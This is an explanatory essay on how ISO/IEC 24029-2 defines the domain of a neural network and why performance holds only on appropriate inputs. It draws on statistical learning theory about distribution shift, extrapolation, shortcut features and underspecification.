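# The domain of operation of a neural network and why performance holds only on appropriate inputs

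## What ISO/IEC 24029-2 means by a domain

The domain of a neural network is the set of inputs it may receive, described by attributes of the environment in which it works. This is the meaning used in ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Its fifth clause connects the domain to performance by stating that a network can achieve its goal only on appropriate inputs. For example, a face detector at a passport gate works on faces of a certain size, seen roughly from the front. Its accuracy there gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on faces filmed from a rooftop.

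A neural network is a program made of many small computing elements joined by weighted links. Each element multiplies its inputs by the weights of their links, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The whole network is then a function, $f$, from one list of numbers to another. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output a score for each possible label.

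To train a network, developers gather examples for which they know the right answer, called the training data, and an optimisation program changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the average error on those examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network computes outputs for new inputs, a phase called inference. Practitioners call these inputs "production data", as ISO/IEC (2021) notes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the overview that forms Part 1 of the same series. Field inputs are the inputs a deployed network actually receives, whether or not anyone planned for them.

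Performance is a measured figure for how well the outputs match the right answers. The simplest such figure is accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly. Any such figure depends on which inputs go into the measurement and on how often each kind occurs, in other words on the distribution of inputs. If $P(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_x P(x)\,c(x),$$

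where $c(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is correct and 0 if it is not. The network supplies $f$; the place where somebody installs it supplies $P$. A few more terms follow from this. The training distribution covers the kinds of input in the training data and their frequencies. Distribution shift is a difference between it and the distribution of test or field inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those that the training distribution produces. And robustness is the ability of a system to keep its level of performance when conditions vary.

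### Definitions 3.1 to 3.4

Part 2 deals with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving a statement about every input in a set $D$, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. Such a proof requires someone to specify $D$, which is why the standard needs the notion of a domain. This also explains some of the definition's oddities.

The standard defines a domain as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment" (3.1). An attribute (3.2) is a property of an object that people or machines can distinguish by quantity or quality, such as the length of a sentence, the size of a face, or the presence of a hat. A bounded domain (3.3) is a set with a finite number of objects, and a bounded object (3.4) is one represented by a finite number of attributes. In mathematics, a bounded set can be infinite, like the set of numbers between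 0 and 1, but such a set would not be a bounded domain under 3.3.

ISO/IEC illustrates the definitions with examples from language and images, and the two language examples seem to conflict. According to the example under 3.1, each sentence always has a maximum length, even though the number of possible texts is unlimited. According to the example under 3.3, there are infinitely many valid English sentences. But a vocabulary of $V$ words and a maximum of $L$ words per sentence allow at most $V + V^2 + \dots + V^L$ sentences, which is a finite number. The examples are consistent only if the developer imposes the maximum, because English itself has no longest sentence. For example, a system has a bounded domain if it accepts one sentence at a time from a fixed vocabulary and rejects any sentence over fifty words. Whether a domain is bounded can therefore depend on the developer's specification.

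### What clause 5.2 claims and what it requires

Clause 5.2, "Notion of domain", states that most AI systems have a particular environment in which people can define and evaluate their performance, and that robustness is inseparable from the domain in which the network operates. This corrects the earlier definition in Part 1 of robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no network can literally do. Part 1 also contains the reason for the correction. A goal such as "robust to inputs unlike the training data" is too vague to test, because the same network may fully meet it for inputs that follow a new distribution within the domain and completely miss it for inputs from a different domain.

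ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses the notion of domain to capture a limit of current technology, which is that a network is "technically capable of achieving its goal only if it is operating on appropriate inputs". The clause gives no evidence for this central claim, and because the claim is about current technology, it may not hold for later technology. It also makes appropriate inputs necessary for success, but they may not be sufficient.

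The claim that a neural network's performance holds only on appropriate inputs can be tested once someone decides beforehand, without looking at the network's answers, which inputs are appropriate. If "appropriate" just meant "the network gets the answer right", every input it got wrong would be inappropriate by definition, and no observation could count against the claim. The claim also has to be about performance over many inputs, because a classifier may label an absurd picture correctly by luck.

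The clause goes on to list three pillars for the concept. A set of clearly defined attributes *shall* determine the domain. The specification of the domain *should* be sufficient for the system to carry out its tasks as intended. The training data *should* be representative of the data that developers expect at inference. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A developer who wants to claim conformity must therefore describe the domain clearly, but the standard only recommends that the description suffice for the task and that the training data match it, even though the network's performance depends on both. Even if the training data perfectly match the inputs developers expect, the network can still receive other inputs in use.

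Under the standard, establishing a domain also involves specifying *all* the data attributes that the network needs to achieve its goal, which is a very high bar. In vision, speech and robotics, the attributes are mostly numbers, such as the intensity of some pixels or the amplitude of a sound. In work on language, graphs or program code, they may be words or edges. Developers can also use attributes to make new instances from old ones, for example by turning a photographed face through five degrees. A robustness specification should therefore set bounds on the attributes, because a test or proof needs a limit on how far the face is turned.

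### A sentence that the published clause lacks

The joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence circulated a draft of Part 2 for a vote that ran from July to October 2022, and the final text appeared at the end of July 2023. Several changes between the two tightened the wording. For example, ISO/IEC (2022) wrote in the draft that a domain "needs to be" determined by clear attributes "to be of practical use", while the published version uses "shall". Directly after the sentence on appropriate inputs, the draft gave the example of a network operating in an environment whose relevant features and qualities were all taken into account in "design, training and deployment". The published clause omits this example and does not separately explain the word "appropriate".

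The missing example is useful because it shows where a relevant feature can go wrong. The consequences are easy to infer, though they aren't spelled out in either version.

During design, the developers may leave an attribute out of the specification. Suppose the specification for a face detector covers size, angle and occlusion but not lighting. A large, frontal, unobstructed face in a dark corridor is then inside the domain as written, but the detector misses it. Comparing the input with the specification would not reveal the problem, because the specification omits lighting.

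The training data may not represent the domain. The specification includes half-profile faces, but the developers trained the network on identity card photographs, which were all taken from the front. A half-profile face is then inside the domain but out of distribution. The developers can fix this by adding half-profile photographs to the training data, or by narrowing the specification if they cannot get them.

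Inputs in deployment may lie outside the domain. For example, if an installer mounts the camera on the ceiling, faces may appear at a steep angle or only 25 pixels wide. The specification and the training data may both be correct in this case. Either the installation has to change, or some component has to detect inputs outside the domain and withhold the output.

Let $D$ be the specified domain. An attribute has been omitted when $c(x)$ depends on something that the description of $D$ does not mention. Training data are unrepresentative when the training distribution puts little or no weight on some part of $D$. Field inputs fall outside the domain when the field distribution puts weight outside $D$. These faults can occur together, and it is seldom possible to tell from a single bad output which of them caused it. Only the third fault can be detected from the input and the specification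 alone.

### The face-capture example, attribute by attribute

The standard's fullest example of a domain is a short set of requirements for capturing faces, attached to definition 3.1. The first is that a face must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels. This attribute is well specified because it is a number that a program can measure, and each face either passes or fails. But it has no upper limit, so a face too large to fit in the frame would pass.

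In the example, half-profile faces are detectable "at a lower level of accuracy" if most of the facial features remain visible. Such faces therefore belong to the domain, but a different performance figure applies to them, which ISO/IEC does not give. The example also doesn't specify how many features count as "most".

In the example, the detector copes to some extent with occlusion, where a scarf or another person hides part of the face, but detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible. The word "typically" makes this a tendency rather than a strict limit, so the detector may well find a face that is 65% visible and may miss one that is 75% visible.

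The last attribute is the angle of view. The wording is clumsy, but the natural reading is that performance is best when the camera is level with the face and degrades when the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. The example does not give an angle at which detection stops.

Of these attributes, only size works as a plain condition for belonging to the domain. The others describe how performance falls off. The standard requires clearly defined attributes, so the example would need more work before anybody could use it as a specification, though it is there to illustrate a definition and introduces its list with "such as". The list also omits lighting, which clause 5.1 of the same document mentions twice as something that varies in practice, once for medical scans and once for self-driving vehicles. A developer who copied the four attributes into a real specification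 would commit the design fault described above.

### How large a bounded domain can be

A bounded domain can still be too large to check input by input. The standard's other example is the set of valid RGB images of $n$ pixels, with 8 bits for each of the red, green and blue values. There are at most $256^{3n}$ such images, because each pixel has three values and each value has 256 possible settings.

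Take images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers. That is 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values, and so

$$256^{150{,}528} = 2^{1{,}204{,}224} \approx 10^{362{,}500}$$

possible images. A machine that had tested a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would by now have tested fewer than $10^{36}$ of them. The domain is finite, and for the purposes of exhaustive testing this makes no difference. BSI, the British standards body, gives the same reason in its page on the proposal for Part 2: testing each input is out of reach, either because there are too many or because the domain of use is open and hard to confine.

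Hardly any of these images are pictures of anything, and a counting argument shows this without defining what a picture is. A lossless compression program gives every image its own file, and there are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ different files of up to $k$ bits. Such a program can therefore shorten fewer than one in $10^{36{,}250}$ of the images by a tenth or more. Ordinary photographs commonly shrink by more than a tenth because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so photographs of that kind are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An image drawn at random from the full set would look like the static on an untuned television. The network would still return a label for it, because the network is a function defined on every array of the right size.

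Restricting the domain to sensible pictures does not make it testable either. A single photograph of a face may have 150,528 values. If each can stay as it is or move up or down by one step out of 256, ignoring values already at the end of the scale, there are $3^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{71{,}820}$, versions that no viewer could tell apart. Testers can only sample these, and ISO/IEC concedes in Part 1 that the variation among the inputs tried is unlikely to be large enough for any guarantee. Samples can be used to estimate how a network performs on a given distribution, but a statement about every input in the set needs a proof.

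### Weak points of the definition

The count exposes an ambiguity, because Definition 3.1 refers to *possible* inputs and clause 5.2 to *appropriate* ones. If "possible" means everything the network can take in, the domain of an image classifier is almost all static and cannot mark the limits of the technology. The second reading, surely the intended one, is that "possible" means possible given certain attributes of the environment. The domain then shrinks to something like the appropriate inputs, and the two clauses fit together. But inappropriate inputs are also possible in that environment, in the ordinary sense of the word, such as when a pigeon lands in front of the camera or a child presses their nose to the lens. The definition works best if the domain is always a *specified* one, a set that somebody has written down, so that the pigeon lies outside it because the specification excludes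 it.

A second difficulty is that a set has a sharp edge, whereas performance in the face example sinks gradually with the angle. Views from 29 and 31 degrees above hardly differ, and no discovery about the network will show that the domain ends between them. Developers can still define a set by choosing a minimum performance $t$. If $p(a)$ is the performance at attribute values $a$, the domain is all $a$ with $p(a) \ge t$. The edge then depends on $t$, which depends on what the detector is for, since more misses are acceptable in a photo album than at a border post. But this construction brings back the danger of circularity, because it defines the domain by where the network succeeds. Developers who use it have to set $t$ and the edge using one body of data and then test the claim on another.

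The definition also leaves out how often each input occurs, since a set gives no member more weight than another. Performance figures, as the formula for accuracy shows, are averages that weight inputs by their frequency. A detector that finds 98% of frontal faces and 80% of half-profile ones would find 96.2% of faces at an entrance where 90% are frontal and the rest are in half-profile, but 89% at a side door where the two are equally common. The network is the same at both doors and every face is inside the domain, so knowing the domain alone isn't enough to predict the difference.

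How much this omission matters depends on the kind of claim. A proof that covers every input in $D$ holds however often each input occurs, so frequency can be ignored for the worst-case properties that Part 2 is mainly about, such as stability and sensitivity. But a claim such as "97% accurate" depends on how often each input occurs. The recommendation on representative training data implicitly involves frequency, since data can hardly represent what one expects at inference if the proportions are wrong, but definition 3.1 does not include it.

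### The intended domain in draft Part 3

Part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, partly fixes this. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the project to 22 August 2023, three weeks after Part 2 came out. In the draft of December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) describes a domain as a region, defined by meaningful criteria, of all the data points that could in theory be inputs. This clears up the ambiguity about "possible", because the possible inputs are the whole space and a domain is a region within it. A space can contain many domains, and the one for which the developers designed the network is its *intended domain*.

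In-domain robustness concerns special conditions that can occur within the intended domain, including outliers and rare events, while OOD robustness concerns data or conditions that typically occur outside it. The draft's running example is a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness includes how the system handles distant background voices, a cheap microphone or a corrupted audio file. It also includes how the system handles technical terms borrowed from English, which are atypical words but part of the German spoken in Germany. Austrian German, with its own vocabulary and pronunciation, lies outside the intended domain. Developers may still measure how the system performs on it so that users know what to expect if they use it in Vienna, but this does not make it a system for Austrian German. Depending on the purpose, the assessors may add Swiss German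 or test every variety of German, including those of Luxembourg and Liechtenstein.

One of the draft's methods also quantifies the gradual decline. Assessors measure performance on in-domain data and on out-of-domain data, then compare the drop with a threshold fixed in advance. The system counts as robust in that respect if the drop is smaller than the threshold. Someone still has to decide which data count as in-domain. A system can have a small drop and still perform poorly on both data sets. A recogniser that gets 60% of words right in Hanover and 59% in Vienna is robust by this measure but of little use in either city.

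The ISO/IEC 24029-2 draft is inconsistent about whether a change in how often different inputs occur counts as leaving the intended domain. In its example, men and women speak equally often in the intended domain, but in use 80% of the speakers are men. The observed performance can change, and the draft treats this as a robustness concern. It classifies the case as OOD robustness because data "distributed differently" count as outside the intended domain, even when each recording could have come from within it. The intended domain therefore includes proportions as well as a region of inputs. However, a later subclause discusses robustness to distribution shift under in-domain robustness, so the 80% case could be classified either way.

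The draft also uses "out of distribution" (OOD) differently from machine learning researchers. Researchers usually compare an input with the training data, while the draft's examples compare it with the intended domain. Suppose the developers trained the German recogniser only on studio recordings. A crackling telephone call from Berlin would then be out of distribution in the researchers' sense, but in the draft's sense it would be a question of in-domain robustness. Both usages are reasonable, and a report that a system "handles OOD inputs" means little unless the reader knows which one is intended.

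As far as ISO's public records show, none of this is a published standard yet. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and in June 2026 ISO/IEC listed Part 3 as a final draft awaiting formal approval. The published edition may differ from the December 2025 wording, as Part 2 differed from its draft.

### Inputs to a network and conditions in the world

Engineers who build automated vehicles have a concept that looks like the domain and differs from it in one respect. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work: types of road, speed range, weather, time of day, region. Builders of ships, trains and farm robots use the term as well. An ODD consists of conditions in the world. A domain in the sense of 24029-2 consists of inputs to a network, and between the two stand a sensor and whatever processing its signal undergoes.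 (A system's intended purpose, the use for which its provider supplies it, is a third thing again.)

The 40-pixel requirement shows how the sensor connects input attributes to conditions in the world. A camera whose focal length equals 1,000 pixel widths renders a face 16 centimetres broad at about $160/d$ pixels, where $d$ is the distance in metres. For this camera, the input attribute "at least 40 pixels wide" therefore amounts to the world condition "within four metres". With a lens of half the focal length, the same attribute requires people to come within two metres. Half the faces that used to qualify may then fall outside the domain, even though the corridor, the people in it and the network are unchanged.

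One can write this as $x = s(w, k)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ is the state of the world and $k$ is the state of the sensor, including its lens, mounting, software and any dirt on its glass. The domain ought to contain every input that the sensor can produce while $w$ stays within the ODD and $k$ within its tolerances. If the developers forget about $k$, an insect that hits the camera can cause the network to receive images from outside the domain even when the car is on a dry motorway at noon, well within its ODD. Conversely, a life-size face on a poster gives a detector an input that meets all the requirements for size, angle and occlusion, even though no person is there.

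Definition 3.1 combines the two levels, since the members of the set are inputs but are described by "attributes of the environment". The face example also combines them, by listing the size in pixels, which is a property of the image, with the height of the camera, which is a property of the room. Including properties of the room helps installers, who can check a camera's height with a tape measure. However, the description fits the inputs only as long as the sensor behaves as the developers assumed.

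For a deployed network, the domain that matters is its domain of operation, the one over which people intend it to run. The phrase appears in the title of clause 7.5.2, "Robustness on a domain of operation", in the standard's section on operation and monitoring. The free preview includes the definition of a domain but shows only the title of this clause, so readers have to buy the standard to learn what ISO/IEC advises about a domain in operation. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC states that the goal for systems in use is to verify that the domain in which people use the system is still compatible with the one on which they validated it. The draft requires them to collect representative data from that use regularly and to apply the original thresholds again.

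## Theory of why a trained network can fail outside its training conditions

Statistical learning theory offers an argument for the claim in clause 5.2, and it begins with what training optimises. Let $P$ be the distribution that produces inputs $x$ together with their right answers $y$, and let the loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ measure how bad the output $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. Developers want a network with a low average loss over everything $P$ can produce. Statisticians call this average the risk:

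$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Developers cannot calculate it, because they do not know $P$. They have $n$ examples, so they minimise the average over those instead:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, and most neural networks are trained with some version of it. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same score, even if their outputs differ on every other input.

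Developers then test the trained network on held-out examples. If they draw $n$ test examples independently from $P$, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$ of the true rate with at least 95% probability. With 10,000 test examples, that margin is 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds for a network of any size, as long as nobody used the test examples to build or choose it. But it covers only the average error on new inputs from the same $P$. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) compares this to testing a student only on the types of problem covered in class.

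Their main example shows that a small change in the inputs can void the guarantee. A developer trains a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits the data is to answer according to the animal. Another does the same when the pixel is red but gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules are correct on every photograph with a red pixel, but the second is wrong on every photograph with a yellow one. A network can represent either rule nearly as easily as the other. Nobody seriously expects a real network to fail in this way, but theory that assumes a single distribution cannot explain why it doesn't.

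### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint probability of an input $x$ and its answer $y$ factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)P(y\mid x) = P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and researchers classify distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a speech recogniser trained on office recordings may be used in a car, where recordings contain engine noise, but the correct transcript of a recording does not depend on whether it comes from an office or a car.

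In label shift, $P(y)$ changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose a classifier for chest X-rays catches 90% of pneumonia cases and clears 90% of healthy patients. Its accuracy is 90% regardless of how many patients have pneumonia, but the share of its alarms that are correct varies. If half the patients have pneumonia, 90% of the alarms are correct. In a screening programme where 5% have it, only 32% are correct, because most of the alarms come from the many healthy patients.

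In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) discusses a spam filter that moves from one group of users to a new user. If the new user considers a newsletter spam but the old users wanted it, the filter cannot tell this from the newsletter's text.

A network's measured performance can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the network and the set of possible inputs stay the same. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for men and 9% for women, and everyone says the same number of words. Its average error is 7.0% if half the speakers are men, 5.8% if 80% are men, and 8.2% if 20% are men.

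*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the change in risk as a separate term. If $Q$ is the distribution in deployment, then

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

and ordinary statistical theory deals only with $R_P(f)$. If the developers tested the recogniser on equal numbers of men and women, $\Delta$ is $-1.2$ points where 80% of the speakers are men and $+1.2$ where 80% are women. A shift can therefore improve performance. The average also stays between 5% and 9% for any mix of men and women as long as the error for each group holds, and a buyer who knows both figures can work out the average for their own users. But neither figure sets a limit on the error for children if nobody tested the recogniser on them.

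### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David and colleagues asked how large the error in a new place can be. They use "domain" differently from ISO/IEC, for a distribution over inputs together with a rule that assigns the right labels. By their definition, the three mixes of speakers are three domains. Training takes place in a source domain $S$ and use in a target domain $T$. Let $h$ be a classifier with two possible outputs, chosen from a class $H$, such as all the classifiers that one network can become by changing its weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

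$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S,U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda .$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error rate in the target domain, the quantity of interest, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate in the source domain, which an ordinary test can estimate.

The divergence $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how different the two domains are by how often classifiers in $H$ disagree on each. Any pair of classifiers has one disagreement rate on a sample of source inputs, $U_S$, and another on a sample of target inputs, $U_T$. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs in $H$. Computing it requires no labels, because the classifiers are compared only with each other.

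The square-root term accounts for each sample having only $m'$ inputs. The number $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $H$, the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$ that any single classifier in $H$ can reach. If it is large, no classifier in $H$ suits both domains, and training on the source is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled data from the target, because it involves counting errors there. Suppose both domains produce exactly the same inputs, but every right answer in the target is the opposite of the one in the source. The divergence is zero, the source error may be zero, and the square-root term shrinks as the samples grow. Yet a classifier that is perfect in the source is wrong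 on every input in the target. Here $\lambda = 1$, since the two error rates of any classifier add up to 1. Nobody could detect the reversal from unlabelled inputs, because it leaves them unchanged, but even a small labelled sample from the target would expose it.

Ben-David and colleagues expect labelling rules to differ little between domains in practice, so this case is not typical. More often, the bound is too loose to be useful. If the VC dimension $d$ is only 1,000 and each sample has 100,000 inputs, the square-root term alone is about 1.98 at 95% confidence, although no error rate can exceed 1. Modern networks usually have much larger VC dimensions.

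The divergence also often overestimates the risk of failure. In the red pixel example, the two rules never disagree in training but always disagree on photographs with a yellow pixel. Half the divergence is then 1, the largest possible value, although the simple rule still works perfectly. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the divergence is virtually never low in practical cases of interest. A high value of the bound therefore does not predict failure. The bound is more useful as a list of what a developer would have to know, including one item that cannot be learned from any amount of unlabelled data.

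### Outputs far from the training data

The bound applies to any classifier. Other work is about how neural networks in particular behave on inputs far from their training data.

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common function that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph is two straight pieces joined at a kink. A finite ReLU network has finitely many kinks along any straight path, so its output follows a straight line after the last one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that along paths leading away from the origin, this happens almost as soon as the path leaves the training data. Straight lines fitted to the outputs there always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved a version of the result for an idealised two-layer network with infinite width and infinitely small training steps.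 At distance $t$ from the origin, the slope of this network's output differs from its final slope by an amount that shrinks like $1/t$.

Suppose a developer trains a ReLU network on $y = x^2$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and it fits well. At $x = 1$ the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues at that slope, its output is $1 + 2(x-1)$. At $x = 3$ this gives 5, where the true value is 9, and at $x = 10$ it gives 19 instead of 100. A real network's outputs would differ somewhat, depending on how well it matched the slope at $x = 1$. Tests between $-1$ and $1$ would show an almost perfect fit and would not reveal the errors outside that range.

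The straight line can be correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough training data that surround the origin and so cover every direction. In their experiments, the error was much larger when they held one input constant in the training data or restricted some inputs to one sign. They compare these gaps to a set of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts and never in meadows.

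Extrapolation also depends on the functions built into the network. Networks that used the hyperbolic tangent in place of ReLU could extrapolate the hyperbolic tangent but not other functions, and networks that used squaring could extrapolate a quadratic if they had two layers but not if they had four. In algorithmic tasks such as finding shortest paths, networks worked on larger graphs than those in training when the developers had built the task's non-linear step into the design.

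In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets and found that the outputs usually drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best answer a network could give if it ignored its input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10% for each.

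Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how signals pass through the layers. After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to a small set of directions, and the signals from familiar inputs lie largely along them. Signals from unfamiliar inputs align less with these directions, so they tend to shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues calculated the output that the biases would produce alone and found that it was close to the best constant answer.

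If a network's outputs move toward the best constant answer as inputs become less familiar, a developer can design the training task so that this answer is a cautious one. In one task, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 points, and abstaining earned nothing. A blind guess among ten classes earns $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points on average, so the best constant answer is to abstain. Networks trained to predict the points for each answer abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers, whose best constant answer is still one of the classes, kept labelling the images.

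The drift has exceptions, and Kang and colleagues cannot yet say when to rely on it. When they altered handwritten digits to mislead a network, its outputs moved further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but gave higher ages when they added speckled noise, perhaps because uneven texture resembles wrinkles. A runtime monitor that relied on the drift would miss the misleading digits and the noisy faces.

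These findings are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, since a constant output is a straight line with a slope of zero. The two groups changed their inputs differently. Xu and colleagues mostly increased numerical inputs along a line. Kang and colleagues used images, whose pixel values have a maximum, and changed the kind of image instead, for example from photographs to sketches. Both sets of experiments are evidence against the common belief that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, but a regular output can still be wrong.

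### Shortcut features and underspecification

A shortcut feature predicts the right answer in the training data but not in some setting where people use the network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink marks around lesions doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctors that the rest of the image might lack, so a network with the lowest possible training risk would have to use it. In deployment the marks would not yet be there, because the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis.

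In that case the training data favour the wrong rule, but often they favour no particular rule. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks with equally good results on held-out data. The red pixel example is a case of this, since the data favour neither rule.

They also give an example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at the start and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early case numbers grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so $\beta$ and $D$ cannot be estimated separately from them. With either $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ or $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$, the rate is 0.2 per day, so cases double every three and a half days and the early curves are identical. At the peak, however, about 5% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 48% in the second.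 A program that fits the early data cannot distinguish between the two cases, so its answer depends on where its search started.

Large networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images can also vary much more on altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. On ordinary test images their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images the average was far lower, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images had no clear relation to its accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best test score would not reliably choose the most robust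 one. The size of the effect depends on the shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied positions and settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one copy of the network, roughly tripled that copy's error but hardly affected copies with different random weights. Retraining with new random weights can therefore help diagnose why a network fails. If it learned a shortcut because of the data, every copy should show it, whereas underspecified behaviour varies between copies. This matters for the standard because two developers could follow the same specification, use the same representative data and report the same accuracy, yet deliver networks that behave quite differently when the inputs change.

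### Why the domain is not the space between the training examples

It is natural to picture an appropriate input as one that lies between the training examples. The convex hull of the examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages, makes this idea precise. For points on a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting the output for an input inside the hull is interpolation, and doing so for an input outside it is extrapolation.

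Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, object that almost no new input lies inside the hull once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem that a new point drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions is likely to fall inside the hull of other points drawn the same way only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them, which is 11 trillion for $d = 100$. Part of the reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 1,000 dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius contains more than 99.99% of the volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already drawn the same conclusion from this geometry, even for new inputs from the training distribution.

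Real images behave similarly. When Balestriero and colleagues kept only 147 values from each ImageNet picture, less than 1% of the total, a negligible share of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. They found a similar result for the internal signals of a trained network, which computed 512 numbers for each picture. With only 30 of those numbers, the share of test images inside the hull had already dropped to 1%.

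Whether an input lies inside the hull does not determine whether it is appropriate. Networks do well on these same test images, which lie outside the hull. The average of two training photographs of faces is always inside it, yet is a double exposure that may not look like a face. Distance from the training data may still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images in its image-classification work lie outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

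The standard's use of attributes partly avoids the problem. A face seen from 20 degrees lies between faces seen from 10 and 30 degrees, even if its pixel values do not lie between theirs, and with few attributes the training examples can fill the space between the limits. The examples still have to include combinations of attributes, because a set with large half-profile faces and small frontal ones may contain no small half-profile faces. This approach also works only if the attributes are the ones the network's answers depend on.

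### When generalization beyond the training distribution is possible

Aaronson and colleagues turn that last condition into a theorem. Suppose each input has $n$ features, the true rule $f$ depends on at most $k$ of them, and the learned rule $h$ also depends on at most $k$. Let $A$ be the set of all features that either rule uses. If $h$ fits enough training examples perfectly, then with high probability its error is at most $\epsilon$ on every new distribution that matches the training distribution on $A$. All other features may change in any way whatever. The number of examples needed is roughly

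$$m \approx \frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ now limits the VC dimension of the rules on any $k$ features, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The cost of having many irrelevant features is small, because $n$ appears only inside a logarithm. In a second version, the match on $A$ can be approximate, provided that no sizeable group of inputs in the new distribution was too rare in training.

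The set $A$ must include every feature that $h$ uses, even those irrelevant to the right answer. If the learned rule reverses its answer when the pixel is yellow, the pixel belongs to $A$, and a change in its colour breaks the match. ISO/IEC asks developers to specify all the attributes that a network needs to achieve its goal. These correspond to the features of $f$. The theorem suggests that developers also need to know which attributes the trained network uses, and these are hard to identify from millions of weights. Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to rules that depend on a few combinations of features, which suits neural networks better, but those combinations are no easier to identify.

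Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler model than a neural network, a logistic regression that predicts from survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained it on Californians and tested it on Texans, using up to 711 columns of data. With about 100 columns, its accuracy, averaged over high and low earners, was 87.5% on other Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, its accuracy was 87.6% on other Californians but 77.3% on Texans. Testing only on Californians would not have revealed this drop. They present the result only as an association, since they could not check whether the data met the conditions of the theorem.

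Other recent theory also replaces the assumption of a single distribution with another assumption. *Into the danger zone* (2026) shows that certain very smooth functions allow stable extrapolation, with an error that shrinks at a known rate, if the new inputs stay within a region that depends on how smooth the function is. This helps only when the smoothness is known in advance. According to a theorem in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), no algorithm can succeed across all possible changes of environment without assumptions about what causes what, though it may still succeed across some.

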